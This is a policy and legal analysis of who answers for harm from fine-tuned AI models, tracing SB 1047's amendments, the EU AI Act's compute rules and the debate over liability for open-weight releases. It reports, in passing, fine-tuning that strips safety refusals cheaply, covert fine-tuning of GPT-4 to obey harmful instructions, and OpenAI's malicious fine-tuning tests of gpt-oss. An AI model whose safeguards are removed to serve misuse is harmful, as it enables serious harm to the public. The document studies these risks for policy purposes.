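# Legal responsibility for fine-tuned AI models: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and later laws

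## What is a fine-tuned derivative, and why must the law say who answers for it?

Legal responsibility for a fine-tuned AI model comes into question when one company trains and releases a model, somebody else retrains it, and the result causes harm. Retraining costs little compared with building a model, and it can change almost anything about how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union adopted its AI Act the same year, and several US states have since passed laws of their own. All of these lawmakers had to decide how much responsibility stays with the original developer, who trained and released the model, and how much moves to the modifier, the person or company that changed it.

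### Weights, fine-tuning and control

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. A fixed architecture determines how a computer combines these weights with a piece of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever skill the model has.

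Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on additional data. The new dataset is usually far smaller than the original one. A medical software firm might use clinical notes, while a developer who wants the model to decline dangerous requests will use examples of declining. The result is a fine-tuned derivative, a model with its own weights whose ability comes mostly from somebody else's training run.

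Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange the ways to customise a model on a scale from light to heavy. At the light end, a company only writes instructions for the model or connects it to a store of documents, and the weights don't change. Fine-tuning lies near the heavy end, and beyond it comes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, divide this scale by separating the "model", which is the trained parameters plus the architecture, from the "system", which includes whatever a company builds around the model, such as the interface. This distinction can decide a case. They cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model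 because components they had built around it had elicited the output. A court cannot separate fine-tuning from the original training in this way, because both act together in one set of weights.

How much an original developer can do about a modification depends on where the weights are. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. (Few of these models are fully open-source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.) The modifier works on its own machines, and the original developer gets no notice of the changes. Weights also spread quickly and irreversibly, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so the developer cannot take back a release.

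Some developers instead sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without ever holding the weights. The developer can therefore inspect the data, limit the amount of training and cut a customer off. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists large developers that claim to do some of this already. Customers can sometimes evade these controls. The paper cites researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it would act on harmful instructions. Customers may also damage a safeguard without noticing, because they cannot examine the weights. Still, original developers have so much less control over open models that Williams and colleagues judge many of the duties a legislature might place on these developers to be impractical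 for such models.

Many people modify existing AI models. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others.

### Measuring a modification

Lawmakers who want to treat a touch-up differently from a near-rebuild need some measure of size. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or modifying a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model the estimate needs only two inputs:

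training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

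The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. In one example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. The guidelines also specify what counts as training compute. A developer who generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten must include the compute used to generate all 100, but may leave out the compute for safety evaluations.

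Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A modifier can estimate it before release, from the formula or from records of chip use, and convert it to dollars at a market price. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended a rule based on compute share as fair, arguing that an original developer whose model others have changed only a little "did most of the work" and should bear the consequences. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also uses compute, but its reason is that not every modifier who fine-tunes a model should count as having created a new one.

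Williams and colleagues want any such criterion to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not overly inclusive. Compute is easy to measure but much weaker as a proxy for risk. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. As Mowshowitz noticed in SB 1047, a fixed cost threshold also corresponds to more compute each year because chips get cheaper.

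### An invented model and four modifications

To compare the rules, suppose a developer trains a language model with 500 billion parameters, all active for every token, on 60 trillion tokens and then releases its weights. The training compute would be 6 × (5×10^11) × (6×10^13), or about 1.8×10^26 FLOP. That is a large amount, but no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

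The price comes from Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), which assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, giving 2.88×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP then takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Mowshowitz rounds this to $70 million, or $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP, and at that rate the invented model costs about $126 million to train. This price is low even for 2024, because it leaves out bugs and failed runs, for which Clark would add another 50%. The modifications below all use the same rate.

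| Modification | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute | Cost at the 2024 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 3×10^19 | about one six-millionth | $21 |
| B | 6.7 trillion | 2×10^25 | 11% | $14 million |
| C | 13.3 trillion | 4×10^25 | 22% | $28 million |
| D | 23.3 trillion | 7×10^25 | 39% | $49 million |

A hobbyist could pay for A out of pocket, while D would be a major investment for most companies. SB 1047's thresholds and the EU's one-third test fall between the four, so the same modification can be treated differently under different rules. The question is hard because a modification as small as A can undo safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections against misuse.

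### Duties, liability and who could bear them

"Answering for" a model can mean having a regulatory duty or being liable for harm. A regulatory duty applies before anything has gone wrong. It might require a company to test a model, document it, register it or report incidents, and a regulator can punish a breach even if nobody was hurt. Liability is an obligation to pay for harm that has already happened, usually after the injured person sues. The two can apply to different people. A legislature could require the original developer to test how its model behaves after fine-tuning, and still make the modifier pay for any damage. Regulation and liability are also connected, since a court deciding whether a developer was careless may well consider regulators' instructions or official guidance.

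Most liability of this kind depends on whether someone took reasonable care, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Courts expect more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and when precautions are easier to take. Someone who took reasonable care is not negligent, even if harm followed.

The injured person must also prove causation, which normally means showing that the harm would not have happened without the careless act and that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

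Hacker and Holweg would settle causation for modified models largely by running the same tests on the original and the derivative. If only the derivative produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable. If the original already produced it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer is liable, and if both contributed, they may share liability. This seems right for one of their own examples, a model that falsely accuses someone of a crime because the fine-tuning data contained news reports of similar accusations. It works less well when the modification is meant to remove refusals. The original model passes the test because it refuses, even though the dangerous knowledge in the derivative's output came from the original training run. Proof is also a problem. Williams and colleagues note that claimants know far less than developers about how a model works, and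 that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because the causal link is so hard to show.

A legislature has four basic options: it can hold the original developer responsible, the modifier, both of them, or nobody.

Holding the original developer responsible gives the best-resourced party a reason to test its model against likely modifications before release. Economists would call that party the least-cost avoider, the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Hacker and Holweg argue that one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream. But no developer can foresee every modification, and a developer liable for all of them may forbid fine-tuning or stop publishing weights. This rule also gives the modifier little legal reason to be careful.

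If only the modifier is responsible, the person who chose the data and knows what the derivative is for has the incentive to prevent harm. But the original developer can then release a capable model with weak safeguards and leave others to deal with the consequences. Many modifiers are individuals or start-ups who could not pay for a catastrophe, and some would be impossible to find. Heavy duties might also drive honest modifiers out of the market while malicious ones ignore the law.

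Shared responsibility gives both the original developer and the modifier some incentive to prevent harm. Under its strongest form, joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole sum from either party, and the two then settle the split between themselves. In practice the claimant will sue whoever has money, which for modification A almost certainly means the original developer. Duties are easier to divide. Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model under general conditions and the modifier test the derivative in the setting where people will use it. Contracts can also shift the cost. For instance, the modifier can promise to cover the developer's losses, though that promise is worth little when the modifier is an anonymous downloader.

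If the law holds nobody responsible for a fine-tuned model, experimentation costs least and victims bear the losses. Few people argue for this outright, but a legislature can create it by accident. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, under a law that places safety duties only on original developers. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and the law does not cover the organisation, so nobody has to test the result. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described responsibility for harmful modifications of open-weight models as unsettled.

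The choice between these options looks quite different for modifications A and D. The company that makes modification D has spent $49 million and run more than a third as much training as the original developer did, so few people would find it strange to treat the result as that company's own model. The person who makes modification A has spent $21 and alone decided to remove the model's safeguards, but almost all of the model's ability came from the original developer.

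## Who would have answered for a modified model under California's SB 1047?

Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept its duties for a modified model unless the extra training exceeded a threshold, in which case the modifier would have taken them on. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature then amended it ten times, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and moved the threshold three times.

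### How the dividing line moved

At first, the bill set no limit on how much a model could be modified and still count as a derivative. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 16 April, defined a "derivative model" as any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. The safety duties applied only to developers of models that were not derivatives, so somebody could download a large model, train it for ten times as long as its maker had, and still have no safety duties under the bill. The original developer needed a safety plan that covered derivatives, and it had to count dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives the example of a model built on Llama-3 400B, whose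 safety would have remained Meta's responsibility.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the bill for having no reasonable test to distinguish a derivative model from a new one. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, considered this its biggest flaw. Without such a test, a company that released a model's weights might have become fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained from them.

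The California Legislature fixed this with an amendment on 5 June. A modified model would no longer count as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute that had gone into the original. Modifiers need the original figure to apply that rule, so, as Mowshowitz noted, the amendment also required developers to give them enough information to work it out.

The percentage had lasted about two weeks when, at a hearing on 18 June, an Assembly committee proposed replacing it with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. The committee's analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), doesn't explain why a fixed number is better than a percentage. The committee's main concern was that nobody yet knew the right number, and it proposed that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in. For the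 smallest model under the bill, 3×10^25 FLOP is nearly a third of the original training compute, and the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens on which GPT-4 had trained, according to leaked figures.

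The power to revise the threshold would not fully have solved this problem. A threshold low enough to match OpenAI's figure would have treated hobbyists as developers, and any higher threshold would still have left the original developer responsible for changes it could not predict.

The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer escape most of the bill by copying its own model onto other machines and calling the copy a derivative. From June onward, the bill gave developers duties for both covered models and "covered model derivatives."

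The California Legislature's text of 3 July contained the fixed threshold but no minimum cost, and critics feared that the new Division would set the threshold low enough to cover small fine-tuning projects. Wiener's amendments of 15 August ruled this out. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure. Only the modifier's own fine-tuning would count, since a downloaded model might already have been fine-tuned by others to an unknown extent. The amendments also removed the Division and gave the power over compute thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency.

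Over the same months, the bill's standard for the original developer became easier to meet. In April, the developer's tests had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability, taking later modifications into account. By June, the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance", and from August it only had to take reasonable care.

### What the final text required

The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Under that version, a model usually became a covered model by being trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, priced at average cloud rates when training began. Fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million also produced a covered model. A "developer" was anyone who did either.

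The bill listed four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, such as access to new tools
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Several of the original developer's duties extended to these derivatives. Before training began, it had to put reasonable protections in place against theft, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". It also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and describe in detail how the tests dealt with post-training modifications.

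Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions, and any resulting harm, back to that derivative. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

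Other duties extended only as far as the developer's control. The developer had to be able to shut down its own copies of the model and any derivatives it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Its duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect against tampering likewise extended to derivatives only if it controlled them. For an open-weight model, most of the developer's duties therefore applied before release, when it tested the model and decided whether to publish the weights.

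Critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled.

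The bill never defined "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. In that case, the original developer would not be responsible. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says judges would probably apply the usual causation test and ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

Suppose somebody uses modification A, the $21 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, to help build a biological weapon. This person could not have spent $126 million training a comparable model, so Calvin's example gives the original developer no defence. The answer is less clear if a competitor had already released an equally capable open-weight model, because the attacker could have used that instead. The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information did not count other covered models as a public source. Its exclusion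 for harms that the developer did not materially enable had no such limit, so a court would have had to decide whether the competitor's model relieved the developer of responsibility.

Even then, the developer would have broken the law only if it had also failed in one of its duties, usually the duty of reasonable care. A court would have considered how good the safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Removing refusals is one of the most predictable changes people make to an open-weight model, so a developer that had never tested for it would have had a weak case.

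Only the state Attorney General could sue under the bill's safety provisions, though victims kept their rights under ordinary law. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the invented model, the maximum would be $12.6 million for a first violation and $37.8 million for a later one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version applied the same percentages to the whole cost of development apart from labour. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

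The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted this liability from the developer to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence making every downloader responsible for the consequences would therefore have had no effect.

### The four modifications under each version

The invented model, at 1.8×10^26 FLOP and $126 million, would have been a covered model under every version of the bill. The table shows who would have been responsible for each modification of it at the 2024 price. The last column follows the sponsors' explanation of the bill.

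| Modification | 16 April: no limit | 5 June: 25 percent | 3 July: 3×10^25 FLOP | Final: 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3×10^19 FLOP, $21) | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| B (2×10^25 FLOP, $14 million) | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| C (4×10^25 FLOP, $28 million) | Original developer | Original developer | Modifier | Modifier |
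| D (7×10^25 FLOP, $49 million) | Original developer | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier |

Responsibility for modification C differs between the two rules because a quarter of the original compute is 4.5×10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the fixed threshold. The difference between the thresholds would be much greater for a larger original model. If the original had been trained with 10^27 FLOP, a modifier would have crossed the fixed threshold after adding only 3 percent of that compute.

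The 25 percent rule may also have left nobody responsible for D. Under the June text, D was no longer a derivative, but the modifier had duties only if D was a covered model in its own right, which required more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. D meets those conditions only if the original training counts towards the total. The later versions settled this by explicitly making a heavily fine-tuned model a covered model.

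The final bill also left the original developer with some responsibility for modified models. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described a model like C or D as the modifier's responsibility "rather than yours". But the original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. If C caused a catastrophe that the original developer should have anticipated, the Attorney General could have argued that the original release had materially enabled it.

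### The gap for cheap fine-tuning

The definition of a fine-tuned derivative appears to contain a drafting error. Under the enrolled bill, the official text that went to the governor, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Modification A cost $21. It is neither an unmodified copy nor a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, so read literally, the list of derivatives leaves it out, unless "combined with other software" covers any model run inside a program. That reading would include practically every model and make the cost condition almost irrelevant.

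The July text didn't have this problem, since it counted any copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP as a derivative. The final bill uses the same cost phrase in two definitions. In the definition of a covered model, it works as Calvin described, keeping small modifiers from becoming developers. In the definition of a derivative, it also removes small modifications from the original developer's responsibility, which is the opposite of what was intended. At the 2024 price, $10 million buys about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, so the literal definition covers only fine-tuning between 1.4×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP. That range includes B but hardly any of the modifications people actually make to open models.

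Nobody seems to have pointed this out at the time. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which must be what the drafters meant. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that fine-tunes costing under $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. The law firm Pillsbury left both the compute limit and the cost condition out of its summary, so by its account every fine-tuned covered model would be a derivative, including C and D. Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), repeated the condition correctly and then defined a developer without commenting on the condition.

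The error would probably have mattered less than it first appears, because several important duties did not depend on the word "derivative". The bill defined post-training modification to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost, and it required the original developer's tests to assess the risks of such modifications. Critical harm included harm that a covered model "materially enabled", and modification A could not exist without the covered model underneath it. The Attorney General could have built a case on the release of the original model without calling A a derivative. The duty to make a model's actions traceable would have been harder to apply to A, because it applied only to covered models and their derivatives.

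A lawyer could also have argued that "the cost of which" refers to the threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP instead of the compute that the modifier actually used. That much compute costs $21 million at the 2024 price, so the condition would hold and A would be a derivative after all. But the same phrase appears in the $100 million test for covered models, where it plainly means the cost of the developer's own training.

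The better argument is that the literal reading undermines the rest of the bill. The legislature defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a covered model derivative. If A is neither, then a company that started from A and added $49 million of training would not be "fine-tuning", and could escape the rule for large modifiers by first spending $21. The bill also instructed courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". However, courts are often reluctant to read a law broadly when it imposes penalties, and a dollar figure leaves little room for interpretation. The original developer's lawyers would certainly have argued for the literal reading, but a court would probably still have held the developer to its duties for A.

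Falling prices would have made the definition harder to save. The bill used market prices at the start of fine-tuning to calculate its cost, and Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 FLOP, the compute limit, to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. On the assumptions behind the 2024 price, the cost falls below $10 million once an H100 chip rents for less than about 96 cents an hour, or a newer chip does the same work for that money. After that, no fine-tuning within the limit could cost more than $10 million, so the category of fine-tuned derivatives, read literally, would be empty. The grammatical reading that might have saved the definition would fail too, because even 3×10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million. The Government Operations Agency could have raised the limit, but that would have returned only fine-tunes costing more than $10 million to the category.

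Cheaper compute also causes trouble if the bill worked as its sponsors intended. At $0.20 per 10^18 FLOP, modification C costs $8 million, which is below the $10 million floor, so responsibility for it returns to the original developer. D costs $14 million and stays the modifier's responsibility. At $0.10, D costs $7 million and also returns to the original developer, although it adds more than a third of the original compute. The floor would gradually have brought back the problem that the 25 percent rule had fixed in June, with original developers answering for models that other people had largely retrained. Apart from annual adjustments for inflation, only the legislature could have changed the floor.

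No court ever had to resolve any of this, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

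## Should a developer answer for what others do to its model?

The best-known attacks on SB 1047 appeared in early August 2024, so they addressed the July text, not the bill that reached the governor. Wiener's amendments of 15 August changed wording that some of them had criticized, but the complaint about modified models continued. In September, after the legislature had passed the bill, LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* described open-source developers who still feared liability for what customers might do with technology the developers couldn't control.

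### Would liability end open release?

Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, objected that SB 1047 would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that no developer can "predict every possible use of their model", and that developers would therefore "pull back and act defensively". Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, extended the argument in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published the next day. She wrote that small companies have advanced models only because bigger companies give them away, and that a company liable for strangers' misuse will naturally stop doing so. Lofgren accepted that the dangers of open models might justify this loss, but she cited a July 2024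 federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not restrict them yet. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

The bill would not have applied directly to most of the people these critics worried about. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that even the largest Llama model of that summer, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, less than half the bill's threshold. A start-up that built on Llama would have had no duties under the bill, but its worry was that Meta might not publish the next Llama model. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, accepted in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that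 people could raise this objection in good faith.

Li and Lofgren also wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in large models, so anyone building on one could suddenly lose it. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That was the intention, but the July text was less clear. Nine days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm and perhaps the bill's loudest opponent, had pointed out that the text limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but didn't limit it for covered models themselves. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticizes the bill's opponents, agreed that this wording was ambiguous. The August amendments added the same limit for covered models. Wiener's letter said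 much less about Lofgren's main point, liability for other people's misuse, explaining only that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any they found.

Critics also tended to describe the developer's duty as a guarantee. Under the July text, developers had to provide "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean certainty, and under the final text they had only to take reasonable care. Brooks (2024), the head of public policy at Stability AI, still used the word "guarantee" in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* on 23 August, after the amendments. Brooks wrote that developers would have to promise that nobody could use their model to cause $500 million of economic losses, even after spending $10 million on modifying it. The bill defined critical harm more narrowly than this, and fraud through a messaging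 app, one of Brooks's comparisons, would hardly have counted.

Brooks was right that the original developer would have had to account for a great deal of modification. At the 2024 price, $10 million would pay for training the invented model on another 4.8 trillion tokens, and the original developer would have kept its duties for the resulting model. No developer could test more than a small fraction of the changes someone could make with that much training. Reasonable care would mainly have required the developer to address predictable changes, such as removing the model's refusals.

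Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, worried in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that developers would be judged in hindsight. A developer might release a model with safeguards it honestly considers reasonable, and a few years later, when opinions have shifted, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they weren't. Ng was writing before the August amendments, which removed two other things that alarmed him, the threat of perjury charges and the Frontier Model Division, but left the hindsight problem. Mowshowitz replied that negligence law works this way for everybody. Calvin added that AI developers already have the same duty under ordinary law, because an open-source licence can disclaim liability only towards the person who accepts it, not towards a stranger whom the model later harms. This is a good answer to the claim that SB 1047 invented a new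 kind of liability, but it doesn't make juries easier to predict. The August amendments helped a little with that by listing what a court should consider.

The duty to make a derivative's actions traceable is harder to defend. Brooks compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Mowshowitz answered that the bill required only reasonable efforts, not perfect attribution. But a developer can do very little to trace a model on a stranger's computer, so a court would probably have required very little, and the duty would have achieved almost nothing. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview conducted after the bill had passed, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley called it "essentially impossible" for open-source companies to track changes to their code. He thought the amendments had helped these companies but that compliance would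 still be a significant burden.

Calvin's main argument relied on a hypothetical case. Suppose Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that the model can easily attack critical infrastructure through previously unknown software flaws. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals for a very small sum and causes a catastrophe. If any modification ended the original developer's responsibility, Meta would not be responsible for a misuse it had foreseen in detail. Such an exemption would leave the most dangerous open models with practically no rules, because people who want to misuse them are the most likely to modify them.

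Mowshowitz put the same argument as a dilemma. If the attacker could have done the harm by other means, the developer isn't liable. If the attacker couldn't have, and no reasonable precaution would have helped, the developer shouldn't have released the weights. This argument works well when the developer knows which case applies, but before release it often doesn't. A company that gives a model away earns little from most of its uses but would bear the cost of a lawsuit after a rare disaster, so it might hold back a model whose benefits to everyone else outweigh the danger. Negligence law is supposed to weigh such benefits, but a developer can't know before release how a court will weigh them. SB 1047 would probably have discouraged some harmless releases. Lofgren went much further, predicting that developers would stop releasing open models. Her closest evidence was that Meta had withheld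 one advanced model from Europe because of the rules there.

### Should the law target misuse instead?

Ng also wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. For instance, he would have welcomed a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Andreessen Horowitz argued that federal law already punishes people who build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so special duties for AI developers would add little. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) recommended regulating AI systems rather than models. He later added that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, this had always been the aim, but a mistaken definition had obscured it.

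The most careful case for looking at use is *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), a March 2024 essay that did not discuss the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the information needed to identify misuse. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They concluded that most defences belong where the attack arrives, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. If the same is true of catastrophic misuse, it makes little sense to ask whether a developer's safeguards would survive fine-tuning, because the unmodified model was not safe either.

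Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was largely true of biological weapons. The information was already online, they wrote, and the hard part was the laboratory work, where an attacker's questions look like anyone else's questions about biology. Wiener's letter to Lofgren instead cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

How widely the argument applies depends on this factual disagreement. If a model gives an attacker nothing new, SB 1047 would not have held the original developer liable anyway, because the model would not have "materially enabled" the harm. If the model supplies a skill the attacker lacks, that skill usually comes from the original training run, and the developer can look for it before anyone else has the weights. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures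 belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not argue for exempting developers either. They called responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and thought that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs when it happens. They also pointed out that a developer has a reason not to search too hard for ways to misuse its own model, because if it finds one it cannot fix, it must either hold the model back or admit to releasing something dangerous. They proposed that outsiders do the testing, but the same incentive is also a reason for a legal duty to test, which SB 1047 contained.

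Punishing only the person who misuses a model may also fail in practice because that person, like other modifiers, may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse. That would catch people who run modified models on a commercial service, but not those who run them on their own machines. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener defended the bill as a way to encourage the original developers to take precautions without unduly burdening open development.

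Still, the critics had found a real omission in SB 1047, which placed no duties on someone who spent $21 to strip a model's safeguards. Existing law might have applied to that person after harm occurred, but the legislature could also have regulated the deliberate removal of safeguards while keeping the original developer's duties.

### Cost as a measure of danger

Li called the bill's threshold for covered models arbitrary, and Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar criticism of 10^26 FLOP thresholds in general. Calvin partly agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that the bill would miss some dangerous models and that its threshold was arbitrary in the way a speed limit is. But he argued that if the law had covered any "dangerous" model, companies could not have known in advance whether it applied to them, and start-ups would have had much more reason to worry. He also doubted that any state law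 could contain a dangerous model that cost only $10,000 to make. He preferred to concentrate on expensive models, where the law could change what developers did.

Those are decent reasons for using cost to decide which original models to regulate, but they do little to justify using it to decide when responsibility should pass to a modifier. Cost is a much worse guide to how dangerous a modification is. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. SB 1047 was meant to address this by keeping the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, so the bill would still have covered a dangerous change that cost little to make.

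The weakness is clearer with expensive modifications. Suppose the company behind modification C spends its $28 million teaching the invented model to write better Portuguese. The company becomes the developer of a covered model and is responsible for every dangerous ability the model already had, even though it added none of them and the original developer knows far more about them.

Andreessen Horowitz misread the fine-tuning threshold. It warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP, but those models had used that much compute in their original training. The bill counted only the compute spent on fine-tuning a covered model, and 80,000 Hours noted that no covered models existed in August 2024.

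### What original developers can do before release

In 2024 the two sides had little evidence about what an original developer could achieve. Lofgren wrote that the necessary evaluations did not yet exist, and Meta said that benchmarks for the bill's required tests did not yet exist either. Two studies from August 2025 provide better evidence.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which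 are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have increased biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

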